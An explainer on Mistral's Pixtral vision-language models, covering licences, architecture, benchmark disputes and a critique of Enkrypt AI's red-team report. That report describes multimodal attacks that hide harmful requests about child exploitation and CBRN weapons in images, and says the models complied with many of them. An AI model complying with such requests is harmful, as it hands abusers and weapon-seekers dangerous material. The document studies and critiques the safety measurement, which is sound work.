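# Mistral's Pixtral models and the 2025 red-team report on their harmful outputs

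## What are the Pixtral models, and on what terms were they released?

Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large are AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text. The French company Mistral AI released Pixtral 12B in September 2024 and Pixtral Large that November, and let the public download both. In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that the two models readily wrote text on child sexual exploitation and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

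Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta. It is now Europe's most valuable AI company, valued at about €21 billion in September 2026. Mistral offers many of its models as free downloads and makes money from hosted access and commercial licences.

### Vision-language models and open weights

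A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. The Pixtral models are vision-language models, which do the same with input that can also include images. A user can, for example, upload a photograph of a restaurant receipt and ask for the total with a tip added. Pixtral does not generate images. Mistral added image generation to its chatbot, Le Chat, on the day it released Pixtral Large, but that feature ran on Flux Pro, a separate model from the German company Black Forest Labs.

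Mistral let people download the models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine how a model turns an input into an answer. Someone who has the file and a large enough computer can run the model without contacting Mistral. They can also train it further on their own examples, which may teach it a new task or weaken its tendency to refuse certain requests. Mistral can't filter the inputs and outputs of a copy on someone else's computer or cut off its user, as a company can when it keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet.

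Releasing a model's weights provides less than releasing it as open source. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code that anyone can use to rebuild the program. Weights are closer to the finished program. People can run and alter them, but would need the training data and training code to rebuild them. Many people ignore this distinction. For example, The Decoder's *French AI company Mistral releases its first multimodal model Pixtral-12B* called the model open-source and also noted that the company had given no information about its training data.

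Mistral's announcement of Pixtral disclosed only that the training material interleaved images with text. On its help pages, Mistral AI states that it does not disclose its datasets or its "training logic", in order to protect its intellectual property and the quality of its models. In its *Mistral Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on openness, gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data. An outsider who gets an alarming answer from Pixtral therefore cannot examine the training material behind it. Mistral has since published a little more about at least one newer model. In a summary dated August 2026, Mistral AI (2026) disclosed that it had trained Ministral 3 8B partly on conversations with users who had not opted out, and partly on synthetic data from its own earlier models.

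### The releases

Mistral released Pixtral 12B before formally announcing it. On 11 September 2024 the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2024), in *Pixtral 12B*, pointed readers to a post in which Mistral had shared an unlabelled torrent link. A torrent spreads a file among its downloaders' own computers, so there is no central copy to withdraw. Mistral presented the model at an event in San Francisco the same day, but the hosted version was not yet available. The formal announcement, Mistral AI's *Announcing Pixtral 12B* (2024), followed on 17 September, with instructions for using the model in Le Chat, through Mistral's paid programming interface (API) or on one's own hardware. Mistral AI's legal register, *Models*, lists the model under 11 September, while its list of product updates, *Changelog*, lists it under 17 September.

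The changelog also records that on 6 November 2024 Mistral AI began multiplying the temperature users set for the hosted Pixtral 12B by 0.43. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. From that day, the hosted model set to 1 behaved like a downloaded copy set to 0.43, so its answers were steadier than those of a downloaded copy set to 1. This matters when comparing tests of the model.

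Pixtral Large followed on 18 November 2024. It has 124 billion parameters (another word for weights), about ten times as many as its predecessor. Mistral AI's *Pixtral Large* (2024) presented it as an extension of Mistral Large 2, the company's flagship text model at the time. Mistral released an updated Mistral Large the same day, but on the download page it names the July 2024 version as Pixtral Large's base.

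A third version number appeared on 8 April 2025, when Amazon's cloud division, AWS, added "Pixtral Large 25.02" to Bedrock, a service through which customers use other companies' models without running them themselves. In Mistral's numbering, 25.02 means February 2025, while the original Pixtral Large is 24.11. It is unclear what, if anything, changed between the two. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Pixtral Large 25.02* (2025) lists the same size, input limit and three headline benchmarks as Mistral did in November. A longer AWS blog post mentions no change either, but it may be unreliable, since it also wrongly calls Pixtral Large Mistral's first multimodal model. Mistral's changelog has no entry for 25.02, and AWS's current documentation page, *Pixtral Large*, gives the model with "2502" in its identifier a launch date of 19 November 2024.

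All this suggests that 25.02 is the November model under a new label, perhaps repackaged for Amazon's servers. But neither company has said that the weights are identical, and modest retraining could leave the size and the benchmark list unchanged. Test results from the Bedrock version therefore probably apply to the version people downloaded, though this isn't certain.

### Two licences

Mistral released Pixtral 12B under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the licensed work for any purpose, free of charge. People who pass the model on must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. They get no warranty and no right to Mistral's trademarks. They need not publish their modified versions, and Mistral cannot revoke the copyright permission. Mistral AI's *Model weights*, part of the company's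 documentation, slightly overstates this freedom when it describes the licence as permission to use the model "without any constraints".

For Pixtral Large the company used a contract of its own, the Mistral Research License. It starts out generously, with free permission to use, copy, modify and distribute the model. Then clause 3.2 confines all of that to "Research Purposes", and the definition of those two words does most of the work. Mistral AI requires that the use be solely for personal, scientific or academic research, and also that it be non-commercial, with no direct or indirect link to business operations. It gives examples of what falls outside:

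- company employees or contractors using the model in their daily tasks;
- any activity meant to bring in revenue, including a test or a proof of concept;
- any distribution by a commercial entity, even free of charge, and even as a hosted service.

The restriction also covers the text that Pixtral Large writes, which users may use only for research even though Mistral claims no ownership of it. If a user breaks the terms, Mistral may end the licence, and the user must then delete every copy. Downloading is also more formal than it was with the torrent, because users must first give contact details and accept the licence on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

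Mistral's announcement offered Pixtral Large for "research and educational use", but the definition in the licence never mentions education. On a strict reading, the licence therefore doesn't cover a lecturer who demonstrates the model to a class, even though the announcement does.

Businesses that need broader rights can buy the separate Mistral Commercial License, which covers testing as well as production. When Mistral AI introduced an earlier restricted licence, for a code-writing model, it explained that partners were building high-margin products on its free models and that this "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence".

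Suppose, then, that a hospital, a university laboratory and a start-up all want a model to read scanned medical letters.

| | Pixtral 12B (Apache 2.0) | Pixtral Large (Mistral Research License) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | May run it on its own machines, retrain it on its own records and use it in daily care | May not use it in daily care without a commercial licence; a non-commercial study might qualify |
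| University laboratory | May study it, modify it, publish the result and later sell it | May study and modify it and share the modified version for research; may not turn the model or its answers into a product |
| Start-up | May build a product on it, sell that product and keep the modified weights secret | May not run a trial aimed at revenue, or host a free demonstration, without a commercial licence |

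The licence terms in the left-hand column are simple, though medical and privacy law still apply to the hospital. The limits of those in the right-hand column are less clear. Mistral's example about daily tasks refers to people who work for "companies", and a public hospital may not be one, but this hardly helps the hospital because processing patients' letters is not research. A study by its doctors probably fits the definition if the hospital is public, but at a private chain a link to "business operations" is hard to rule out. The same phrase becomes a problem for the laboratory if an industrial sponsor pays for the project. On a plain reading, a security firm that probes Pixtral Large to win customers seems to be in much the same position as the start-up.

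Customers can avoid the research licence by using a cloud provider. Under Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms*, the provider supplies the model and bills the customer, while Mistral licenses the customer directly. Many users probably had no other practical option anyway, because Pixtral Large needs more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Mistral's sample instructions spread it over eight processors. The Pixtral 12B file is about 24 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end graphics card.

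Both licences cover copying and commercial use, and neither lists forbidden subjects. Asking a downloaded Pixtral 12B how to make a nerve agent may well break a criminal law, but it does not breach Apache 2.0. The research licence makes users "solely responsible" for what they generate but sets no further limits on it. In October 2025 Mistral AI still described its downloadable models, including both Pixtrals, as "not tuned for safety". It wanted users to work out moderation for their own purposes, and it referred those who needed a safer model to a tutorial on guardrails, the filters that a developer puts around a model to block harmful requests or answers.

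### Deprecation and successors

Mistral now marks both models as deprecated, and banners on the two original announcements warn that it no longer maintains them. Mistral AI's *Pixtral 12B* (2024), the documentation page for the smaller model, gives the date as 2 December 2025. Its page for the larger model, *Pixtral Large* (2024), gives 27 February 2026.

Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, a deprecated model still works on the company's servers until a retirement date, normally after six months' notice, and requests to a retired model fail. Six months from the Pixtral models' deprecation dates would have ended in June and August 2026, so the hosted versions may already be gone. This is hard to tell from Mistral AI's *Models Overview*, which lists deprecated and retired models in a single table. The policy covers only Mistral's own hosted service. Amazon still listed Pixtral Large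 as active on Bedrock in November 2026, and copies that people downloaded in 2024 run as they did then.

Mistral's general-purpose models now read images, and the Pixtral name appears only in the table of old models. The company directs users of Pixtral 12B to Ministral 3 14B, which it released on the day it deprecated the older model. Both models are licensed under Apache 2.0. The named replacement for Pixtral Large is Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026, but according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), that model has itself been deprecated since 31 October 2026 in favour of Mistral Large 4.

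Mistral Large 4 is Mistral's largest current model. The company opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion parameters, eight times as many as Pixtral Large, but uses only about 52 billion of them to process each token (a small piece of text or image). It accepts up to a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for either Pixtral model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* lists it under the "Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight" licence, another of the company's own.

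## How does Pixtral read an image, and how well did it score?

Pixtral 12B uses a vision encoder with 400 million parameters to turn an image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A decoder with 12 billion parameters then takes those vectors together with the user's text and generates the answer. Mistral AI described both networks in a technical report in October 2024. It trained the encoder from scratch and based the decoder on Mistral Nemo, an earlier text-only model.

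### From pixels to tokens

Pixtral first cuts an image into square patches 16 pixels wide, and each patch becomes one token. A sales chart of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels makes 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in all.

The decoder receives these tokens in a single line, row after row. The same line of sixteen patches could come from a square image of four by four or a banner of two by eight, so Mistral adds a marker token after each row to show the image's shape. In Mistral AI's published code, a different marker replaces the last one to signal the end of the image. The chart therefore needs 63 row markers and one end marker, for a total of 4,096 + 64 = 4,160 tokens.

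Pixtral can process 131,072 tokens at once, enough for 31 such charts with 2,112 tokens left for the conversation. Small images use far fewer tokens, with a 64-by-64-pixel icon taking only 20.

Pixtral takes in images at their natural resolution, as Mistral advertised, but only up to a limit. Willison (2024) gave the size it handles as 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and according to Mistral AI's code documentation, the software shrinks any image above the maximum before cutting it up. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is about 2,480 by 3,508 pixels, so it would be shrunk to less than a third of its width and height, which may make small print unreadable.

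### Why only relative position matters

The encoder has 24 layers, and in each one a step called attention updates every patch's vector with information from other patches. The encoder computes a score for each pair of patches from their two vectors. The higher the score, the more one patch's vector takes in from the other. The vector for a bar in the chart can therefore include information about the label beneath it.

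The scores must depend on where the patches are in the image. Older encoders typically learned a separate vector for each position in a fixed grid, sized for images of, say, 224 by 224 pixels. A larger image has positions for which the encoder has no learned vector. Developers could stretch the learned grid to fit, which often reduced accuracy, or cut the image into square tiles and process each tile separately.

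Pixtral uses two-dimensional rotary position encoding. The encoder groups the numbers in a patch's vector into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it around the origin. Half of the pairs rotate by an angle proportional to the patch's row, and the other half by an angle proportional to its column. The attention score between two patches is the inner product of their rotated vectors, which depends on the angle between the vectors and not on the direction of either one.

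Take a dial that turns 10 degrees per row. A patch in row 3 turns by 30 degrees and one in row 5 by 50, a difference of 20. If the same two patches sat in rows 43 and 45, they would turn by 430 and 450 degrees, and the difference would still be 20. In symbols, let R(a) be a rotation through the angle a, let x and y be the vectors of patches in rows p and r, and let θ be the angle per row. Then

R(pθ)x · R(rθ)y = x · R((r − p)θ)y

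The right-hand side depends on the rows only through their difference, r − p, and likewise for the columns. A label two rows below its bar therefore has the same positional effect on the score wherever the pair is in the chart and whatever the image's size. The encoder can process an image of an unfamiliar shape without stretching anything.

When Pixtral receives several images together, its encoder joins their patches into one long sequence because processing them in one pass is more efficient. A block-diagonal mask stops patches from one image, such as a chart, from mixing with patches from another, such as an unrelated photograph. The mask permits only pairs of patches from the same image. In a table of all pairs, with the images in order along both sides, the permitted pairs form square blocks along the diagonal, one per image.

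### From the encoder to the answer

Each vector that leaves the encoder has 1,024 numbers, but the decoder works with vectors of 5,120, so a small two-layer network converts one into the other. From then on, the decoder treats image tokens exactly like text tokens and numbers them all in a single sequence. In its 40 layers, each token can draw on every token before it, which lets Pixtral compare two images or connect the question to the chart. The decoder then writes the answer one token at a time, adding each to the sequence.

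To test its encoder's design, Mistral ran small training experiments that paired the Nemo decoder with either that encoder or CLIPA, an existing encoder built for images of 224 by 224 pixels. In one run, CLIPA received the whole image shrunk to that size, and in another it received 25 separate crops. Mistral's encoder did much better on charts and documents and about equally well on everyday photographs, as would be expected if its advantage came from keeping fine print legible and the page in one piece.

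According to Mistral's paper *Ministral 3* (2026), the Ministral 3 models use an image encoder with the same architecture as Pixtral's. The family includes the official replacement for Pixtral 12B.

Mistral AI published much less about Pixtral Large. According to its announcement, the model has a decoder with 123 billion parameters, an encoder with one billion, and room for at least 30 high-resolution images, but the announcement doesn't explain how the encoder works. The 30-image figure is consistent with the number of tokens Pixtral 12B uses per image, so Pixtral Large probably uses about the same number.

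### The scores, then and now

Mistral reported results on several standard tests, three of which come up most often.

*MMMU* (2023), by Yue, Ni and colleagues, contains 11,500 college-level problems from 30 subjects, ranging from art to engineering. Each combines text with images such as diagrams, and solving it takes both knowledge of the subject and a good reading of the image. *MathVista* (2023) tests mathematical reasoning about images, including geometry figures, bar charts and plots of functions. According to *Canvas-of-Thought* (2026), it has 6,141 problems from 28 older datasets and three new ones. ChartQA consists of questions about charts, where the answer is usually a number or a label and may take some arithmetic.

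The Pixtral Large scores below come from Mistral AI's *Model Card for Pixtral-Large-Instruct-2411*. For comparison, the last column shows scores for a nine-billion-parameter model from *MMVistaReason* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models with open data. All figures are percentages.

| | Pixtral 12B (2024) | Pixtral Large (2024) | *MMVistaReason* 9B (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
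| MMMU | 52.0 | 64.0 | 73.6 |
| MathVista | 58.3 | 69.4 | 83.6 |
| ChartQA | 81.8 | 88.1 | 87.6 |

Two years on, a model smaller than Pixtral 12B comfortably beats Pixtral Large on MMMU and MathVista. This kind of test has become too easy for the largest current models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.64% in September in Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026), which ranks models on a later version of MMMU. The best human experts scored 88.6% on the original MMMU. Vals AI has stopped running the later version on new models.

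Pixtral Large scored 69.4 on MathVista, the highest in Mistral's own comparison, where Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came second with 67.8. Mistral announced that the model outperformed "all other models", but DeepLearning.AI pointed out in *Mistral's Vision-Language Contender* that Anthropic and OpenAI had reported higher scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The article also noted that Pixtral Large fell short of the scores reported for Qwen2-VL 72B, a smaller open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with a more permissive licence. On MMMU, Pixtral Large trailed both Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o in Mistral's own measurements.

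One of Mistral's demonstrations shows that a model can read a document correctly and still get the answer wrong. A user shows Pixtral Large a German-language receipt, says they had the coffee and the sausage, and asks what they owe with an 18% tip. The model reads the prices, adds them up and calculates the tip correctly, but it counts a "Schweinschnitzel", a pork cutlet, as the sausage.

### Did Pixtral 12B beat its rivals?

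Mistral AI claimed that Pixtral 12B "substantially outperforms all open models around its scale". In its technical report, Mistral added that the model even outperformed Meta's Llama-3.2 90B, which is about seven times as large. The closest rival in size and quality was Alibaba's Qwen2-VL 7B. On the ChartQA benchmark, Mistral's main table gave Pixtral 81.8 and Qwen2-VL 7B 41.2, but Alibaba reported 83.0 for its own model.

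Most of that gap came from the way Mistral marked the answers. For each test, it gave every model the same detailed prompt. On the three tests in the table above, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, then "Final Answer:" and the bare answer. Mistral accepted only an exact match, so if the correct answer was 6, a model that wrote "The answer is 6." got no credit. When Mistral also accepted "Answer:" without the word "Final", Qwen2-VL 7B's score rose from 41.2 to 73.8.

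Mistral used a detailed prompt because many standard prompts don't specify the form of the answer, so strong models lose marks for correct answers in the wrong form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 39.6 on ChartQA with a vague prompt and 87.6 with Mistral's. Mistral chose its prompts so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would match the results their developers had published. But Qwen2-VL 7B's score fell from 83.4 with the vague prompt to 41.2 with Mistral's, perhaps because Alibaba had trained it on short prompts. Pixtral led Qwen2-VL 7B by 41 points with Mistral's prompt, but by only one point with the vague prompt, where it scored 84.3.

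In an appendix, Mistral also reports scores for each rival model with the prompt and marking adapted to that model. It made no such adaptations for Pixtral. Each cell in the table below gives the score under Mistral's common rules, then the score with the adapted prompt and marking, and then the developer's own figure in brackets.

| | MathVista | MMMU | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 58.3 | 52.0 | 81.8 |
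| Qwen2-VL 7B | 53.7 → 63.7 (58.2) | 48.1 → 50.6 (54.1) | 41.2 → 83.4 (83.0) |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 24.3 → 47.9 (51.5) | 23.0 → 46.6 (50.7) | 14.8 → 78.5 (83.4) |
| Llama-3.2 90B | 49.1 → 57.5 (57.3) | 53.7 → 60.2 (60.3) | 33.8 → 91.7 (85.5) |

When the evaluation is fitted to each model, Qwen2-VL 7B overtakes Pixtral on MathVista and ChartQA but stays slightly behind on MMMU. Llama-3.2 90B leads Pixtral by eight points on MMMU, and it also led there when all models were evaluated under the same rules. Only Llama-3.2 11B remains behind Pixtral on all three benchmarks.

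The fitted scores probably overstate the rivals' performance, though. Mistral gave Qwen2-VL 7B a hint about the kind of answer required, such as a number with two decimal places, but didn't give Pixtral one. It marked the Llama models' answers correct if the right string appeared anywhere in the response, so "6000" could count as correct when the answer was "6". Some fitted scores exceed those the rivals' developers had reported. Alibaba reported a MathVista score of 58.2 for Qwen2-VL 7B, which is practically the same as Pixtral's.

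Mistral answers the objection by arguing that following format instructions is itself a skill, and that its rivals lacked it. This argument has some merit, because someone who feeds a model's answers into a spreadsheet needs the bare number every time, and a correct figure inside a sentence may break the process. Pixtral's scores on the three tests barely changed when Mistral marked the answers less strictly.

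Mistral also had its Mistral Large 2 model write ten new versions of the prompt, and marked all the answers by the very lenient rule. Pixtral averaged 56.4 on MathVista, 49.5 on MMMU and 83.8 on ChartQA. Qwen2-VL 7B averaged 53.7, 46.9 and 77.0, and its scores varied more between versions. Pixtral therefore still led with reworded prompts and lenient marking, but by a smaller margin of three to seven points. It clearly beat Llama-3.2 90B only on ChartQA, was about level with it on MathVista, and lost to it by seven points on MMMU.

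But all ten versions of the prompt kept the detailed formatting instructions that had hurt Qwen2-VL 7B. The experiment therefore shows that Pixtral handles detailed prompts well however they are worded, but not which model reads charts better when each gets a prompt that suits it. Overall, the scores suggest that Pixtral 12B was roughly as good as Qwen2-VL 7B at understanding images and clearly better at following formatting instructions. On DocVQA, a test of reading documents, Qwen2-VL 7B scored 94.5 to Pixtral's 90.7 under Mistral's own rules.

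Mistral also claimed that Pixtral gained vision without losing any ability with text. Its technical report supports this with four text-only tests, in which Pixtral beat or nearly matched other vision-language models of similar size. The table of results leaves out Mistral Nemo, the text model Pixtral was built on, so readers can't tell from it whether adding vision weakened the model's text ability.

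### MM-MT-Bench

Tests whose questions each have one short correct answer are a poor measure of how useful a model is in conversation. Mistral therefore built and published its own test, MM-MT-Bench, which has 92 conversations about images. Most of the images are charts, tables, diagrams and PDF pages. The user asks a single question in 69 of the conversations, and the longest conversation has four questions.

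GPT-4o judges the answers. It receives the conversation, a human-written reference answer and the model's answer, which it rates from 1 to 10 for correctness and completeness. In longer conversations, Mistral replaces the model's earlier answers with the reference answers before asking the next question. This prevents an early mistake from affecting later answers, but the test therefore doesn't measure whether a model can recover from its own errors.

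Pixtral 12B scored 6.05, ahead of Llama-3.2 90B at 5.50 and Qwen2-VL 7B at 5.45. GPT-4o scored highest, at 7.72. A judge might favour its own answers, and a company might design a test that suits its own model. Mistral therefore compared the scores with the LMSys Vision leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The correlation was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

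That correlation is high, but it is based on only about ten models, and two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were far ahead of the rest on both measures. Without those two, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.8. The test is therefore better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ranking close competitors. For example, it scored Pixtral just above Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, while human voters rated Gemini 35 points higher.

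The human votes are still the best support for Mistral's claim about models of Pixtral's size, because models on the leaderboard don't lose marks for leaving out the word "Final". In October 2024 Pixtral 12B had 1,076 points, Llama-3.2 90B had 1,071 and Qwen2-VL 7B had 1,040. On this kind of scale, a 36-point lead means voters would prefer Pixtral's answer to Qwen2-VL 7B's about 55% of the time.

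## What did Enkrypt AI test, and what did it find?

Enkrypt AI tested how often Pixtral answers questions it should refuse, whereas the benchmarks described so far measure how well it answers ordinary ones. This is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Safety Report*, published in May 2025, found that the two Pixtral models gave harmful answers to 68% of its prompts on average.

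### The company and its interest

Sahil Agarwal and Prashanth Harshangi, who both have doctorates from Yale, founded Enkrypt in 2022. VentureBeat described the Boston start-up's product as a "control layer" for generative AI. Enkrypt tests its customers' AI models for weaknesses, sells guardrails and helps customers comply with regulations. The software company Anaconda bought Enkrypt in August 2026.

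Enkrypt therefore had a commercial reason to find Pixtral unsafe, because alarming results help to sell guardrails. It may also have had a reason to favor OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of its comparison models. When Anaconda (2026) announced the purchase, it described Enkrypt as a compliance partner of OpenAI, but it didn't say when that partnership began. These incentives don't make the results wrong, but they do mean that outsiders need to be able to check them, and Enkrypt gave little of the detail needed to do so.

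### How the test worked

Enkrypt wrote 500 prompts about child sexual exploitation material (CSEM) and 200 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It divided each set into four sub-categories.

| Set | Sub-category | Subject of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| CSEM | Sexual Acts | Written sexual descriptions of minors, including fictional ones |
| CSEM | Child Sex Exploitation Material | Text that describes abuse material or simulates access to it |
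| CSEM | Blackmail | Threats that force people to take part in exploitation or hide it |
| CSEM | Grooming | Manipulating a child in preparation for abuse |
| CBRN | Chemistry | Making, handling, storing and weaponising toxic agents |
| CBRN | Biology | Weapons based on especially dangerous pathogens |
| CBRN | Radiology | Harmful uses of radioactive material other than in nuclear weapons |
| CBRN | Nuclear Science | Building nuclear weapons or helping them spread |

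The company then turned each prompt into an image paired with text, so that the image carried part of the harmful request. The models answered only in text, so the test produced no abuse imagery.

Enkrypt AI tested Pixtral Large 25.02 through Amazon Bedrock and Pixtral 12B through Mistral's own platform. It compared them with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but didn't say how it accessed those two. The access method matters because a test of a hosted model also measures any filters the host has added. Mistral AI warned on its download page that Pixtral 12B "does not have any moderation mechanisms".

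Enkrypt didn't report its settings either. Mistral was already scaling down the temperature of the hosted Pixtral 12B, so a downloaded copy might have had a somewhat different failure rate.

Human reviewers helped judge the answers. For the CSEM prompts, they looked for implicit compliance, suggestive language and failure to end the exchange. For the CBRN prompts, they considered the quality and relevance of the answer and whether it might violate policy. Enkrypt then calculated an attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer. A suggestive remark and a page of detailed instructions each count as one success, so the rate doesn't measure how harmful the answers were.

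### The results

Besides the 68% average, Enkrypt AI reported that 90% of its CBRN attacks succeeded. If both figures describe the same 700 prompts, about 476 attacks succeeded overall. The CBRN prompts account for 180 of these, which leaves 296 successes among the 500 CSEM prompts, or 59%. If Enkrypt AI instead gave the two sets equal weight in the average, the CSEM rate would be 46%. Either way, about half of the requests concerning the sexual exploitation of children got an unsafe answer.

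Enkrypt AI (2025) reported in its press release that the Pixtral models were 60 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write CSEM-related text, and 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous CBRN information.

The report includes one example about grooming and one about a chemical weapon, with partly redacted answers from both Pixtral models. In the grooming example, both models gave the requested material but added a disclaimer about education and prevention. The visible parts of the chemical-weapon answers contain no disclaimer. Enkrypt was right to treat the grooming answers as failures, since a disclaimer doesn't make the material less useful to an abuser.

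In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish between using red teaming to find examples of bad behaviour, which they describe as a kind of "existence proof", and using it to measure how common that behaviour is. The published examples are enough for an existence proof, because they show that both Pixtral models could be made to comply with requests of the worst kind. They can't show how often this happens or how Pixtral compares with other models.

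### What a 60-fold gap means in numbers

An attack success rate cannot exceed 100%, so a model with one-sixtieth of Pixtral's rate failed on at most 1.7% of the prompts, or 8 of 500. If Pixtral's CSEM rate was about 60%, or 300 prompts, the comparison model failed on 5.

The comparison model failed on so few prompts that one failure more or less changes the ratio a great deal. Pixtral would have been 75 times as likely to fail if the comparison model had failed on 4 prompts, and 50 times as likely if it had failed on 6. Enkrypt gives the same ratio for GPT-4o and Claude, so either the two models had the same number of failures or the company averaged or rounded the figures.

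Enkrypt reports no margins of error. A model that fails on 5 of 500 prompts has an observed rate of 1%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for its underlying rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. A Pixtral rate of 60% could therefore be anywhere from about 26 to about 180 times as high. The CBRN results are even more uncertain because that test used only 200 prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formula makes error bars too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

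Mistakes by the reviewers matter too. Suppose that a is the true share of harmful answers, t is the share of harmful answers that reviewers catch, and f is the share of harmless answers that they wrongly mark as harmful. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the rate they can expect to observe is

ta + f(1 − a)

If a model refuses every prompt (a = 0) and reviewers wrongly mark 1% of its refusals as harmful, they will record about 5 failures in 500. The same error rate would raise the observed failure rate of a model that really fails 60% of the time to only 60.4%. In principle, all the failures that Enkrypt counted against GPT-4o and Claude could be reviewing errors, or the reviewers could have missed a few more.

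The ratio also depends on how many times Enkrypt tried each prompt, which the company doesn't report. If one model gives a harmful answer in 1% of attempts and another in 60%, then with one attempt per prompt the second fails 60 times as often. With ten attempts per prompt, where any harmful answer counts as a failure, the first model fails on nearly 10% of prompts (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and the second on practically all of them, so the ratio drops to about 10.

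The figure of 60 is therefore much too precise, but the gap is probably still large. Even if GPT-4o and Claude had each failed on 15 of the CSEM prompts, three times as many as in the example above, a Pixtral model that failed on 300 would still have been 20 times as likely to fail.

### Inconsistencies in the report

Enkrypt AI gives inconsistent figures for the CBRN comparison. It puts the ratio at 40 for both Pixtral models in its opening summary, but at 18 for Pixtral Large in the results. The range in the press release combines the two numbers.

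The ratios of 18 and 40 make more sense as comparisons with two different rivals than as separate results for Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B. If the two Pixtral models averaged 90% on these prompts, neither can have scored below 80%, so one can't have had twice the rate of the other. At a Pixtral rate of 90%, a ratio of 18 means that one rival failed on 10 of 200 prompts, and a ratio of 40 means that the other failed on 4 or 5. The gap between the ratios may therefore reflect a difference of only five or six answers.

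Other details don't match either:

- Enkrypt attributes the 60-fold CSEM ratio to both Pixtral models in one place and only to Pixtral Large in another.
- It usually names the Anthropic model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but twice as Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal AI at a Crossroads* (2025), the version of the press release sent to news outlets, has 3.7, so the other name is probably a slip.
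- Just before giving the 90% figure, it describes the CBRN test as covering chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity isn't part of CBRN, and this description leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons.

The last of these is the most serious, because it leaves unclear whether the 90% refers to the 200 prompts in the table or to a different set. Some of the confusion probably comes from text that Enkrypt reused from other reports. The report's general description of the method includes distorting audio, which neither Pixtral model accepts, and its advice mentions bias in consumer banking.

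Enkrypt also appears to have published conflicting figures for a later study. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on CBRN requests and found overall success rates from 13% to 94%. *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models*, on Enkrypt AI's website, appears to summarise the same work but gives a range of 18.9% to 84.3%.

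### What the test left out

Enkrypt didn't release its prompts. There are good reasons not to publish 500 prompts designed to elicit text about child abuse, but an independent organisation could have reviewed them. Enkrypt says that some simulate "edge-case" scenarios, and it is hard to judge how a model should respond to those without reading them. When Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another research group, they found harmless questions among them, including one about dating apps.

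In its press release, Enkrypt AI blamed the failures on instructions hidden in images rather than on malicious text. To establish this, it needed to show that Pixtral refused the same requests in plain text, but it reports no such test. Pixtral might have answered those too, in which case better image filtering would not solve the problem. Results from another Mistral model give some reason to suspect this. In their later text-only study, Kumar and colleagues found that Mistral Small gave unsafe answers to at least 89% of direct CBRN requests, compared with 27% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 17% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

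Those results also show how much a ratio depends on the test. Mistral Small did worst of the ten models, but its rate was only three to four times that of GPT-4.1.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are closed commercial models, so comparing Pixtral with them can't show whether it was unusual among models that anyone can download. Enkrypt's researchers partly filled this gap in October 2025. *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues) reported a test that used images, in which attack success rates for Meta's open-weight Llama 4 models reached 89% on CBRN prompts but only 3% to 9% on CSEM prompts. Rates for GPT-4o and the open-weight GLM-4.5V peaked at 17% to 24% on CBRN prompts.

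These numbers allow only a rough comparison with the Pixtral test, because the prompts and the method of judging differed. They suggest that Pixtral's failure rate was exceptional for an open-weight model on CSEM, but not on CBRN, where it was 90%. GLM-4.5V's lower rate suggests that an open-weight model need not have a CBRN failure rate near 90%. If GPT-4o fails on 17% of the prompts in a test, another model can fail at most about six times as often, which is far below the ratios of 18 and 40 that Enkrypt announced in May.

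Enkrypt doesn't say how many people reviewed the Pixtral answers or how often they agreed. In the later text-only study, two people rated each answer, with an agreement score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That study also clarified that harmful instructions count as unsafe even when they come with a warning.

Enkrypt doesn't report that chemists, biologists or weapons specialists checked whether the CBRN answers were correct. A language model can write a detailed, confident answer that would fail in a laboratory, or repeat what is already in a textbook. The 90% therefore measures how often Pixtral answered, and is little evidence of how much it would help someone build a weapon. This objection is weaker for the CSEM prompts, because a sexual description of a child is harmful whether or not it is accurate, and a manipulative message can be dangerous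 without specialist knowledge.

### Enkrypt's recommendations

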